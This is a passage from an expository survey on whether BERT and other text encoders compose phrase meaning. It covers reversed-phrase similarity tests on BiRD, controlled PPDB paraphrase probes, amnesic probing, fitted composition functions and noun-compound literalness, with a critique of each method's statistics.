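*Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics* (Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde, 2025) shows how much such choices matter. The study tested 868 German noun compounds, such as *Erbsensuppe* ("pea soup"), to see whether BERT's vectors could predict expert ratings of how much each noun contributes to the compound's meaning. It varied the vectors compared, the layers and the version of German BERT. For the head noun, the rank correlation with the ratings ranged from -0.234 to 0.433, so a test of only one setting could have given almost any result in that range. The best result came from comparing the head's vector with the average of the surrounding sentence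 in the first layer, while comparing it with the average of the compound's two nouns gave at most 0.290.

### Four ways of scoring

The simplest score requires no training. The tester computes the cosine of the two phrase vectors $u$ and $v$, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Pearson's correlation then measures how well the cosines $c_j$ follow the human ratings $s_j$ across all pairs:

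$$r = \frac{\sum_j (c_j - \bar{c})(s_j - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j - \bar{c})^2 \sum_j (s_j - \bar{s})^2}}$$

The correlation ignores the overall level of the cosines. People rated the similarity of "law school" and "school law" at 0.382, "arms control" and "control arms" at 0.473, and "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812. A model with cosines of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95 for these pairs would get a correlation above 0.99, although it places even "law school" and "school law" close together. A model that averaged fixed word vectors would give every AB-BA pair a cosine of exactly 1, and the correlation would be undefined because the cosines would not vary.

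A low correlation does not prove that the information is missing, since the cosine weighs all dimensions together and a relevant difference may occupy only a few. Testers therefore also train probes. In its linear form, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives it, a probe computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is the frozen vector, $g$ turns the result into a prediction, and training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. For paraphrases, Yu and Ettinger joined the two phrase vectors into one and used a slightly larger probe with a single hidden layer of 256 units. Yu's parse-tree network did poorly by cosine but much better with this probe. Yu offers two explanations: the probe may extract information that the cosine misses, or a yes-or-no decision about paraphrases may simply be easier than matching fine-grained ratings. A more powerful probe would not settle the matter,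 because it could do the composing itself.

A fine-tuned classifier can show that a model is able to learn a distinction, but not that the model learned it during pretraining. Sentence-pair tests and phrase tests also differ in input format. Devlin and colleagues designed BERT to take both sentences of a pair in one input, so attention can match the words of one directly with those of the other. Phrase tests that use cosine similarity encode each phrase separately.

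Masked-word prediction requires no new training because BERT was pretrained to do it. A tester could compare BERT's guesses for "The water entered the body, so the thing that moved was the ___" with its guesses when the nouns in the first clause are swapped. A model that ignored word order would give the same answer to both. But a model could answer both correctly by copying the first noun, so the tester also needs sentences such as "The body was what the water entered". This method tests behaviour directly, but it provides no vector for the phrase and cannot by itself show whether the model composed the meaning or recalled a stored word pair.

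Models that generate text can also state a similarity rating in words, as human raters do. *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?* (2024) uses this method on BiRD.

### Information that a probe extracts and the model may not use

High probe accuracy can be misleading even when the probe is small, partly because properties correlate with words. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical categories, which a probe can predict from word identity alone. Similarly, if "water" were the agent in most training sentences, a probe for agents could do well by recognising "water". The tester can reduce this problem by making each word appear equally often in each role.

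A deeper objection is that the model may not use the information the probe extracts, as happened in the Transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT by removing a property from its vectors and measuring whether word prediction got worse. They trained a linear probe for the property, then projected the vectors so that the probe's weights gave zero on all of them. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They then fed the resulting vectors into BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

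Two of the properties were whether a word begins a phrase and whether it ends one. An encoder would need this information to determine which words to combine. Probes on the last layer predicted the two properties with 85% and 83% accuracy, against about 59% for guessing the most common answer. When the words were visible to the model, removing either property did not reduce its word-prediction accuracy, which was slightly over 94%. When the words were masked, accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.9% without phrase beginnings and to 56.2% without phrase endings. These drops were slightly larger than in the random control. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the result does not show that it ignores them altogether.

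Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, found that this removal method damages unrelated information. Removing grammatical relations took 779 projections, although BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, and word prediction fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. The same number of random projections lowered it further, to 4.7%. A gentler method that removes one direction per category lowered it to 79.5%, while its random control left it at 94.0%. So BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the first experiment implied.

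Dobrzeniecka and colleagues lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries. Their criticism probably matters less there, because removing too much information should exaggerate the model's dependence on a property, and the original experiment found almost no dependence on phrase boundaries. But both methods remove only what a linear probe can extract, so BERT might still use phrase boundaries that it encodes nonlinearly.

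Probe results and task performance can also differ in newer models. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied text generators rather than encoders. In one task, the models judge whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. For example, someone who set a new record set a record, but someone who arrested an alleged thief may not have arrested a thief. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model scored 78.0 on this task and its instruction-tuned version scored 18.0, while probe results stayed above chance and fairly stable across model versions. They did not test whether the models use the information that the probes extract.

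### Why success at one level does not carry over

A model could distinguish "The body entered the water" from "The water entered the body" by learning that the noun before a verb is usually the agent, but that rule doesn't help with "body water", which has no verb. Conversely, a model that had stored "water body" and "body water" as separate units could match the human rating without combining the words, but it couldn't do this for most sentences, which are too rare to store. Even combining neighbouring words would not be enough for "The body that the swimmer saw entered the water", where "entered" comes five words after its subject, with another noun in between.

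Huang and colleagues tested the same models on both phrases and sentences. BERT rejected 88.2% of the non-paraphrases in a part of PAWS made by swapping words, but on BiRD's AB-BA pairs its cosine similarities had a correlation of only 0.016 with human ratings. These results are hard to compare because the sentence score comes from a trained classifier and the phrase score from cosines. The sentence score also counts only non-paraphrases, so a model that rejected every pair would score 100%. The scoring method is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because Yu and Ettinger's trained classifiers did only slightly better than chance on phrase pairs with constant word overlap.

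## Phrase similarity tests that control for shared words

The near-chance classifiers come from phrase tests that Yu and Ettinger ran in 2020 on five pretrained models: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet (which learns to predict the tokens of a text in shuffled order) and XLM-RoBERTa (a RoBERTa trained on about 100 languages). They ran their two main tests twice, once on phrase pairs where shared words could help a model and once on pairs with a constant number of shared words. All five models did well on the uncontrolled pairs, but their scores fell sharply on the controlled ones.

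### Where the human ratings come from

The human scores come from BiRD, which Asaadi, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2019) built and described in *Big BiRD*. They searched English Wikipedia for adjective-noun and noun-noun phrases that occurred more than 30 times in each order, and used the more common order as the target phrase. After further filtering, 410 targets remained, each with its reversal and several other partners. Some partners came from WordNet, a database of relations between words. Most came from the phrase table of a translation system, which links English expressions aligned with the same French one. For example, the partners of "average person" include "ordinary citizen" (0.724), "person average" (0.518) and "country" (0.255).

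The partner is a single word, such as "country", in 1,718 of the 3,345 pairs. Only the other 1,627 compare one two-word phrase with another, although Yu and Ettinger describe the whole set as pairs of two-word phrases.

Raters saw four pairs at a time and picked the most related and the least related. A pair's score is the share of times raters picked it as most related minus the share of times they picked it as least related, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The 427 raters gave 57,482 responses. The instructions told them to watch for word order and, when a phrase had several meanings, to compare the closest meanings. Relatedness is broader than similarity, since a surgeon and a scalpel are related but not alike. Part of the 0.382 score for "law school" and "school law" therefore presumably reflects their shared subject.

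Reversing a phrase usually changes its rated meaning only slightly. The 410 AB-BA pairs have an average score of 0.669, compared with 0.640 for WordNet synonyms and 0.463 for partners from the phrase table. A model should therefore place "adult female" close to "female adult". The harder task is to place "law school" and "school law" further apart, because people rate that pair more than two standard deviations below the average reversed pair.

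### Scores on the full set

The table gives each model's best scores, as Yu lists them, for phrases presented without a surrounding sentence. The best score is the highest across all layers and all five read-outs.

| Model | Correlation, all BiRD pairs | Correlation, AB-BA pairs | PPDB accuracy, overlap varies | PPDB accuracy, overlap fixed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.565 | 0.201 | 95.1% | 64.4% |
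| RoBERTa | 0.562 | 0.222 | 94.6% | 60.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.606 | 0.228 | 95.3% | 63.5% |
| XLNet | 0.568 | 0.070 | 94.2% | 63.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.471 | 0.044 | 92.8% | 58.3% |

On the full set, averaging the phrase's tokens or averaging all tokens gave the highest correlations in every model. In every model except DistilBERT, the correlations for these averages peaked at layer 1, after a single round of attention, and then declined. BERT's correlations stayed fairly level across the layers, while RoBERTa's and XLNet's fell quickly.

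A peak at layer 1 suggests that the later layers contribute little to the score. Older word vectors such as GloVe and fastText, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context, provide stronger evidence. Asaadi and colleagues added the two vectors of each phrase and got a correlation of 0.564 with GloVe and 0.601 with fastText, on the 3,159 pairs for which all the vectors they needed existed. On the full set, BERT's best score was 0.565 and DistilBERT's was 0.606. Addition ignores word order, but this probably lowers the score only slightly, because people rate reversed pairs as closely related. A method that cannot distinguish "law school" from "school law" can therefore reach a score of about 0.6 on the full set.

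The other read-outs did worse on the full set. The final word's vector may have done poorly partly because BiRD's ratings correlate more with the modifier. With GloVe, the first word (the modifier) alone correlated with the ratings at 0.438, and the second word alone at 0.342. The CLS vector contains nothing about the phrase at the input, but it improves quickly as attention mixes the words in. It peaks in the middle layers in most models, though in DistilBERT it kept improving up to the last layer.

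### What a correlation on reversed pairs can measure

A plain average of fixed word vectors gives every reversed pair a cosine of 1, because it adds the same two vectors, $e_A$ and $e_B$, in either order. Adding BERT's position vectors $p_1$ and $p_2$ does not help by itself:

$$(e_A + p_1) + (e_B + p_2) = (e_B + p_1) + (e_A + p_2).$$

BERT rescales each token's vector after this sum, which can make the two averages differ slightly. Otherwise they differ only once attention and the feed-forward networks have processed the words in their positions. Any correlation between the phrase averages and the human scores on AB-BA pairs must therefore come from the model's treatment of word order or from a surrounding sentence.

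Take the three pairs with their human scores, and suppose that two imaginary encoders, P and Q, produce the cosines below.

| Pair | Human score | Average of fixed word vectors | Encoder P | Encoder Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| law school / school law | 0.382 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| arms control / control arms | 0.473 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| adult female / female adult | 0.812 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Pearson correlation | | undefined | 0.01 | 0.99 |

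P and Q produce the same three cosines, but with 0.94 and 0.96 swapped between two pairs. The correlation is almost perfect when "adult female" gets the higher of the two and disappears when "arms control" does. A model therefore fails the AB-BA test only if the small differences among its cosines are unrelated to how much reversing the words changes the meaning.

Yu and Ettinger found a correlation of roughly zero for most combinations of model, layer and read-out. The best scores in their table, 0.20 to 0.23 for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, correspond to about 4% to 5% of the variation in the human scores. The averages that did best on the full set no longer had a clear advantage. The strongest results came from the later-layer CLS vectors of RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and from RoBERTa's phrase average. They think DistilBERT's CLS vector may contain some real information about the composed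 meaning, since it also kept improving on the full set.

### Putting the phrase into a sentence

Yu and Ettinger repeated the test with both phrases of a pair in the same Wikipedia sentence. On the full set, the phrase average became the best read-out in every model and dropped less sharply in later layers. Correlations on reversed (AB-BA) pairs also rose, but stayed below 0.3 in every model. The largest change was in XLM-RoBERTa, whose phrase average had zero correlation on these pairs without a sentence but reached the highest in the study in its final layers.

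Part of the rise may occur because some reversed phrases fit poorly in the borrowed sentence. "She enrolled in school law" reads badly, whereas "female adult" reads naturally in place of "adult female" in most sentences. A model sensitive only to this poor fit would move "law school" and "school law" further apart, as people do.

### Paraphrases that share half their words

Yu and Ettinger also trained classifiers on pairs from PPDB. In the uncontrolled version, the non-paraphrases are random phrases. For example, "are crucial" is paired with "is absolutely vital" as a paraphrase and "are exacerbating" as a non-paraphrase. The set has 13,050 pairs, a quarter of them used for testing. Every model got more than 92% right with its best layer and read-out.

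The controlled version has 11,770 pairs. Every source phrase has as many paraphrases as non-paraphrases, so a classifier cannot learn that some phrases usually get a "yes". Accuracy fell to between 58% and 64%, where guessing gives 50%. With sentence context, the best accuracy was about 60%. Some models did slightly better in the middle layers than in the first or last layers. The test set has almost 3,000 pairs, so chance cannot explain a lead of 8 to 14 points over guessing, but that lead is much smaller than the drop of 30 points or more.

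The two versions differ in more than whether word overlap is held constant. A random phrase is usually about a different subject, while "data infrastructure", a non-paraphrase of "communication infrastructure", belongs to the same field. Part of the fall in accuracy on the controlled task therefore comes from non-paraphrases that are closer in topic, rather than from composition.

### The landmark test

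The same models did well on an older test of composition by the psychologist Walter Kintsch (2001). Each item has a verb with two senses, a phrase that selects each sense, and a "landmark" word that stands for each sense. "Horse ran" should be closer to "gallop" than to "dissolve", and "color ran" should be closer to "dissolve". If a model combines subject and verb, the subject should move the verb's vector towards the right sense.

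Yu and Ettinger used Kintsch's four verbs, which give eight phrases and 16 phrase-landmark pairs, and compared cosine similarities at every layer. The models mostly chose the right landmark. BERT and DistilBERT did well even when the phrase was represented by the verb's vector alone, which can differ between "horse ran" and "color ran" only if attention has added information from the subject. BERT's CLS vector did better than any other model's from layer 6 onwards.

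Kintsch's test does not control for word association. Let $h$, $c$ and $r$ be fixed vectors for "horse", "color" and "ran", and $g$ and $d$ unit-length vectors for "gallop" and "dissolve". If the phrase vector is just the sum of its words, "horse ran" lands nearer "gallop" and "color ran" nearer "dissolve" when

$$h \cdot (g - d) > -\,r \cdot (g - d) > c \cdot (g - d).$$

The verb contributes the same amount to both phrases, so the test requires only that "horse" be sufficiently closer to "gallop" and "color" sufficiently closer to "dissolve". Any set of word vectors trained on ordinary text is likely to meet this condition. The success of the verb's own vector shows that attention transfers something from subject to verb, but general information about horses would be enough to produce that result.

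Yu and Ettinger found that the ranking of models, layers and read-outs on this test resembled the ranking in their uncontrolled results, not their controlled ones. The test has only eight phrases, so one changed answer moves the score by 12.5 points, and there were too few items for a controlled version. Yu later added another of Kintsch's tasks, in which the CLS vector of "the student washed the table" should be closer to that of "the table was clean" than to that of "the student was clean". The results again resembled those of the uncontrolled tests, and Yu suspects that some cue other than the meaning of the sentences led the models to the right answer.

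### Objections to the tests

With only 410 pairs in the reversed set, sampling error gives BERT's score of 0.201 a 95% interval of roughly 0.11 to 0.29. That is far below its score on the full set, but the interval is too wide to rank BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The 0.201 is also the highest score from about 65 combinations of layer and read-out, and picking the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate performance. Choosing the layer and read-out on half the pairs and scoring on the other half would give a better estimate for BERT.

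The human scores of the reversed pairs also vary less than those of the whole set, which lowers a correlation even for a model that is equally good on both. Their standard deviation is 0.118, compared with about 0.195 for all of BiRD, an estimate based on the group averages that Asaadi and colleagues report. The standard correction for a narrower range lowers BERT's full-set correlation from 0.565 to about 0.38, and XLNet's from 0.568 to about 0.39. Their best correlations on the reversed pairs were 0.201 and 0.070. On this rough calculation, the narrow range accounts for about half of BERT's fall and a little over a third of XLNet's. Yu and Ettinger compare the raw correlations, which overstates the fall.

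Noise in the ratings explains much less. Asaadi and colleagues split the responses at random into two halves and computed scores from each half, and the two sets correlated at 0.937. If the random error is as large for reversed pairs as for the others, it makes up about a sixth of the variation in the reversed pairs' scores, and a model that matched the true values perfectly would still reach a correlation of about 0.9.

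Some of the reversed phrases in BiRD are probably fragments rather than phrases that people use. Asaadi and colleagues found candidates with an automatic part-of-speech tagger, and two nouns can be neighbours without forming a phrase, as "person average" does in "the per person average". They removed obscure terms by hand, and every reversal occurs more than 30 times in Wikipedia. Fragments would make the test unfair if people could not agree on how to rate them, but the ratings are too reliable overall for that to be common.

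The Wikipedia requirement also strengthens the negative result. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT were pretrained on text that included English Wikipedia, so they have very likely processed both orders of nearly every pair many times. The low scores therefore mean that these cosines reflect neither stored phrases nor composed ones.

Two-word inputs are unnatural for models that learned from long passages. *Phrase-BERT* (Wang, Thompson and Iyyer, 2021) points out that BERT was pretrained on chunks of 512 tokens, so it hardly ever processed a bare phrase. Testing the phrases in sentence contexts addresses this objection well. Scores rose, as the objection predicts, but stayed below 0.3. However, the reversed phrase never appeared in a sentence of its own. A test that averaged the vectors of "school law" over several real occurrences would be fairer, and Wikipedia contains enough of them.

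The remaining objection is to cosine similarity as a measure. Wang and colleagues cite work that traces BERT's dependence on shared words to anisotropy, the tendency of its vectors to crowd into some directions and leave others almost empty. A few dominant directions can then determine the cosine while the information about composition lies in others. Yu and Ettinger reply with the classifiers, which can weight the dimensions freely and also failed once word overlap was held constant.

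This reply is weaker than it looks because no classifier was given "law school" paired with "school law". The controlled PPDB pairs can also be solved by comparing single words, so failure on them is as much a failure to make those comparisons as a failure to compose.

Wang and colleagues also tested the same classifier design on averaged GloVe vectors for the uncontrolled PPDB pairs. These averages are closer together when two phrases share words, so the classifier could have used word overlap. It scored 47.2%, slightly worse than guessing. If the classifier can miss a cue that is present, a low score does not show that BERT's vectors lack the relevant information.

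Word content is enough to explain why these models agree with human raters on ordinary phrase pairs, and this is hard to dispute because added GloVe vectors perform equally well. The evidence that the models' phrase vectors contain no composed meaning is weaker. It depends mostly on cosine similarities over 410 pairs with a narrow range of human scores, and a classifier trained on reversed pairs could still overturn the conclusion.

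Yu and Ettinger recommend averaging the phrase's token vectors when only word content matters, using middle layers in BERT, later layers in DistilBERT and early layers in the other three models. When the phrase appears in a sentence, middle layers are generally best for all five models.

### Later runs

Researchers have repeated parts of Yu and Ettinger's study with similar results. Wang and colleagues averaged BERT's last layer and got a correlation of 0.444 on BiRD. Yu and Ettinger's figure is higher, at 0.565, because they report the best layer. Wang and colleagues also built their own controlled PPDB set of 19,416 pairs, in which each shared word occurs in both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. For example, "global affairs" is a paraphrase of "world affairs", but "domestic affairs" is not. BERT scored 60.1% on this set and their fine-tuned model scored 68.0%, while BERT scored 86.2% on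 their uncontrolled set. On the AB-BA pairs, Huang and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.016 for BERT in 2023, which agrees with the near-zero values that Yu and Ettinger found at most layers.

Wang and colleagues also illustrate dependence on word content by listing the phrases whose BERT vectors lie closest to "pulls the trigger". The nearest were "pulled the trigger" and "squeezed the trigger", followed by "scoots closer", which shares no words with the original phrase and has an unrelated meaning.

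*A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (2023) suggests that BERT registers word order, even if its cosines do not follow human ratings of reversed phrases. The study measures how far a compound's vector leans towards each of its two words and compares the result with human judgements. The correlation was 0.39 for normal compounds such as "wartime", but fell to 0.11 when the researchers replaced each compound's vector with that of its reversal, such as "timewar". The two figures would be about the same if BERT treated a compound as an unordered pair of words. But most of the reversed compounds do not occur in ordinary text, so the drop may reflect unfamiliar strings as much as a change in which word is the head. People also did not rate the reversals, so it is unclear whether BERT's vectors for them are sensible.

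Whole-sentence comparisons also show the effect of shared words. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares sentences that differ only in one noun compound, in English and Portuguese. The natural English sentences average 23.4 words, more than 91% of which stay the same, and their cosine similarities are high regardless of how the change affects the meaning. Longer sentences share more words and have higher cosine similarities. This relation is weaker in contextual models than in fixed word vectors, but shared words dominate the similarity in both.

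Text generators score higher on BiRD than encoders do. *Traffic Light or Light Traffic?* reports a correlation of up to 0.761 for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 0.445 for BERT and 0.476 for the larger version of BERT. These scores do not separate composition from word content, because they cover the full set, where adding GloVe word vectors already gives 0.56. For one reversed pair, "access road" and "road access", GPT-4 Turbo correctly explained that the first is a road that leads somewhere and the second is the ability to reach or use a road. It then rated their similarity 95 out of 100, while people had rated it 0.684 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both GPT models in the study tended to rate pairs higher than people did.

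There seems to be no published AB-BA result for encoders released in 2025 or 2026, such as UltraBERT. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) compares BERT with embedding models from Google, OpenAI and Mistral, but it studies how phrase vectors relate to the vectors of their words. Jina AI gives one example for its model jina-embeddings-v3, a cosine of 0.9295 between "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and the scrambled "the Germany Berlin is capital of". As the example of encoders P and Q showed, one high cosine is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Testing a new encoder properly would take little work, since BiRD is free to download and Yu and Ettinger have published their code and controlled datasets.

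## Predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words

The AB-BA tests compare a model's phrase vectors with human ratings, but another kind of phrase test does not require ratings. The tester fits a function that predicts a model's vector for a two-word phrase from its vectors for the two words, then measures the function's error on phrases not used in the fitting. A small error means that the model forms its phrase vectors in a regular way, but the vectors may still not capture what the phrases mean, because even a function that ignores word order can have a small error.

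### Addition, weights and affine maps

Most of the functions in use go back to *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition* (Mitchell and Lapata, 2008), which used word vectors made from counts of neighbouring words. In the table, $u$ and $v$ are the vectors of the first and second word, and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted phrase vector.

| Function | Formula | Numbers to fit, for vectors of 768 entries |
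|---|---|---|
| Addition | $\hat{p} = u + v$ | None |
| Weighted addition | $\hat{p} = \alpha u + \beta v$ | 2 |
| Affine map with single weights | $\hat{p} = \alpha u + \beta v + b$ | 770 |
| Affine map with matrices | $\hat{p} = Au + Bv + b$ | About 1.18 million |

The weights are the same for every phrase. The vector $b$ shifts every prediction by the same amount, and the matrices $A$ and $B$ let each entry of the prediction depend on every entry of the two word vectors. Mitchell and Lapata also tried multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. On their count vectors, this matched human similarity judgements better than addition did.

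Addition cannot distinguish "law school" from "school law". Suppose a model has two-dimensional vectors, with "law" at $(3, 1)$ and "school" at $(1, 2)$. Then

$$\text{law} + \text{school} = (3,1) + (1,2) = (4,3), \qquad \text{school} + \text{law} = (1,2) + (3,1) = (4,3).$$

With weights of 0.4 for the first word and 0.6 for the second, the predictions are $(1.8, 1.6)$ for "law school" and $(2.2, 1.4)$ for "school law". They now differ, though their cosine is still 0.987. But the difference has little to do with what the phrases mean. For any two words, reversing the order changes the weighted prediction by

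$$(\alpha u + \beta v) - (\alpha v + \beta u) = (\alpha - \beta)(u - v),$$

which depends only on how far apart the two word vectors are. The same holds for the version with matrices, where the change is $(A - B)(u - v)$.

A model that represented only the words in a phrase, without composing them, could score perfectly on this test. If its phrase vector were the average of two fixed word vectors, $(u + v)/2$, it would point in the same direction as $u + v$, so addition would predict every phrase with a cosine of 1. A model whose vectors distinguished "law school" from "school law", as people do, would necessarily do worse.

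### Phrases from a treebank

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, ran the largest test of this kind on encoders. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with hand-checked grammatical analyses, and used the analyses to split each phrase into two parts, which can be longer than a word. For example, "in the marketplace" splits into "in" and "the marketplace". They ran each phrase and each part separately through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later relative of both) and the text generator GPT-2. To represent each one, they used either the last layer's CLS vector (the last token's for GPT-2) or the average of all last-layer token vectors. They fitted the functions on 90% of the phrases and tested them on 5%, repeating this ten times with different splits of the data.

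The raw cosines between predicted and actual vectors were very high, but they are weak evidence of accurate prediction, because simply using the left part's vector as the prediction gave a cosine of 0.9985 with RoBERTa's CLS vector. To correct for anisotropy, the crowding of the vectors, Liu and Neubig divided the prediction's distance from the right phrase by its distance from a random phrase. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is no better than chance, and 0 means it is perfect. The ratios below are for vectors averaged over tokens.

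| Prediction | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of the left part | 0.806 | 0.842 |
| Vector of the right part | 0.217 | 0.243 |
| Addition | 0.387 | 0.450 |
| Weighted addition | 0.233 | 0.247 |
| Affine map with single weights | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Small neural network | 0.228 | 0.218 |

Liu and Neubig conclude that an affine map predicts phrase vectors well. It was the best function in most of their comparisons. However, copying the right part's vector and ignoring the left part did almost as well for BERT, with a ratio of 0.217 against 0.210. Weighted addition could have matched the copy by setting its weights to 0 and 1, so its slightly worse score suggests that the fitting was imperfect. (The ratios published for BERT's CLS vector are identical to those for GPT-2, presumably through a copying error, so the averaged figures are safer to use.)

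The copy does well because English phrases tend to put a short word first. The most common pattern in the data is a preposition and a noun phrase, and another frequent one is "the" and a noun. In these phrases, the right part contains most or all of the content words. Length has a related effect. If a phrase has $m$ tokens in its left part and $n$ in its right part, and tokens kept the same vectors in every context, its average would be

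$$\bar{x} = \frac{m\,\bar{a} + n\,\bar{b}}{m + n},$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the averages of the parts. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the whole and the right part have nearly the same average. In BERT, the rank correlation between a phrase's length and how well the affine map predicted its averaged vector was 0.71.

### Predictability and human judgement

If a model composed ordinary phrases but stored idioms separately, the idioms should be harder to predict from their parts. Liu and Neubig tested this by pairing idioms with ordinary phrases matched for grammatical pattern and frequency, such as "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". They controlled for frequency because people in earlier datasets tended to rate more common phrases as more compositional, so a model that was sensitive only to frequency could have appeared to agree with people.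 Three annotators rated 1,001 phrases from 1 (not compositional) to 3 (fully compositional).

The rank correlation between these ratings and the models' predictability scores ranged from -0.05 to 0.19, with the highest from RoBERTa's CLS vector. BERT's correlation was -0.02 with the CLS vector and 0.13 with the averaged vector. In pairs where people had rated the idiom as less compositional than its match, RoBERTa's CLS vectors gave the same ordering 60% of the time and BERT's 46%, where guessing would give 50%. With averaged vectors, one of RoBERTa's least predictable phrases was "advertisement revenue", whose meaning is transparent. The phrases people rated least compositional included "gravy train" and "shrinking violet".

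A third comparison tested which part of a phrase contributes more to its meaning. People judged that "gas" contributes more to "noble gas", but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to the one for "noble". Across all models and read-outs, accuracy on this task was between 44% and 53%.

A model that represented every phrase mainly by its word content would produce these results, since the vector for "gravy train" would then be as easy to predict as the vector for "population growth". But the results don't establish that these models represent phrases this way, because the test used only the last layer and fitted one function to phrases of every kind. The results do undermine using predictability to measure compositionality in these models.

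### BERT and newer embedding models

In 2025, *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* compared BERT's last-layer CLS vector with the single vector that embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI return for any text. It used 8,956 English compounds written as one word, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring", and tested six functions for predicting each compound's vector from the vectors of its two words.

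Like Liu and Neubig, the researchers needed a baseline because the vectors are crowded together. They computed the cosines of 1,000 random pairs of compounds and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far their distribution differed from that of the cosines between predicted and actual vectors. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they separate. The table gives the results for addition and for ridge regression, which is the affine map with matrices plus a penalty on large weights. The last column is the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's ratings of how predictable a compound's meaning is from its parts.

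| Model | Addition: cosine | Addition: divergence | Ridge regression: cosine | Ridge regression: divergence | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 | -0.11 |
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 | 0.23 |

BERT has the highest cosines and the lowest divergences, but its vectors for unrelated compounds are so similar that a cosine of 0.891 is unremarkable. OpenAI's cosine of 0.609 is lower but far above what random pairs produce. The newer models' divergences are all just below 0.833, the maximum for a common software version of the measure, which takes the square root of the divergence in natural-logarithm units. If the researchers used that version, the two distributions barely overlap for any of the three, and the small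 differences between the models' divergences mean little.

Multiplication failed for all four models, with cosines near zero for the newer ones and -0.610 for BERT. It probably worked in Mitchell and Lapata's earlier study because their count vectors have no negative entries. Modern embeddings do, and multiplying two negative entries gives a positive one, so the product can point away from both words' vectors.

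The study attributes BERT's weakness to its two-way attention, masked-word training, splitting of words into subwords and smaller size, but did not test these explanations separately. Using BERT's CLS vector to represent the phrase is at least as likely a cause. The other three models were built to summarise a text in one vector, whereas Devlin and colleagues warned that the CLS vector is not meant for that without further training.

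The researchers also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". Mistral's vectors for these were about as predictable as its vectors for real compounds, with cosines of 0.862 and 0.854 respectively under addition. They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture and not from their training data. The result doesn't establish this, because a trained model that receives "zoodough" in pieces could produce a predictable vector just by carrying forward the content of "zoo" and "dough". Separating the effects of architecture and training would require testing an untrained network.

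### Adding concepts instead of words

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, tested whether sentence vectors can be predicted from vectors for concepts, rather than words. They used 2,458 sentences from a dialogue dataset, each labelled with three or four concepts. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark has the labels location, theatre name and genre. There were 47 concepts in 90 different combinations. Guo and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each combination, left one combination out, and estimated a vector for each concept from the remaining ones. They then added the relevant concept vectors to predict the missing average. As a baseline, they shuffled the labels.

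For the widely downloaded sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.776 with the actual vectors, compared with 0.487 for shuffled labels. The correct vector was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% of the time, compared with 4% for shuffled labels. OpenAI's small embedding model did about as well. Because the labels are an unordered list, the test can only detect which topics a sentence vector contains, not, for example, who is doing what to whom.

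Guo and colleagues report that additive structure weakens in this encoder's last layer, where the cosine falls from 0.941 to 0.776. But the shuffled baseline falls further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the gap between them more than doubles. The share of correct vectors among the nearest five falls only from 62% to 59%. The last layer seems to spread the vectors out, which lowers all cosines.

Guo and colleagues also followed BERT through its pretraining, using CLS vectors from models that other researchers had saved at intermediate steps. Before any training, the cosine was 0.9884 with the real labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones, which they take as evidence that additive structure emerges from training. The retrieval figures are evidence against this, because the untrained network already had the correct vector among the nearest five 44% of the time, compared with 48% after two million training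 steps. Requests about cinemas share words, and even a network with random weights turns shared words into similar vectors. The architecture can thus provide much of the additive structure, but only in the form of word content.

### Judging how literal a noun compound is

These methods can also be applied to noun compounds, which vary in how literal they are. *A Systematic Search for Compound Semantics in Pretrained BERT Architectures* (Miletic and Schulte im Walde, 2023) uses human ratings of literalness from 0 to 5, in which "health insurance" scores 4.40, "flea market" 1.52 and "guinea pig" 0.24. Raters also scored the two nouns separately. In "flea market", they gave "market" 4.71 and "flea" 0.38.

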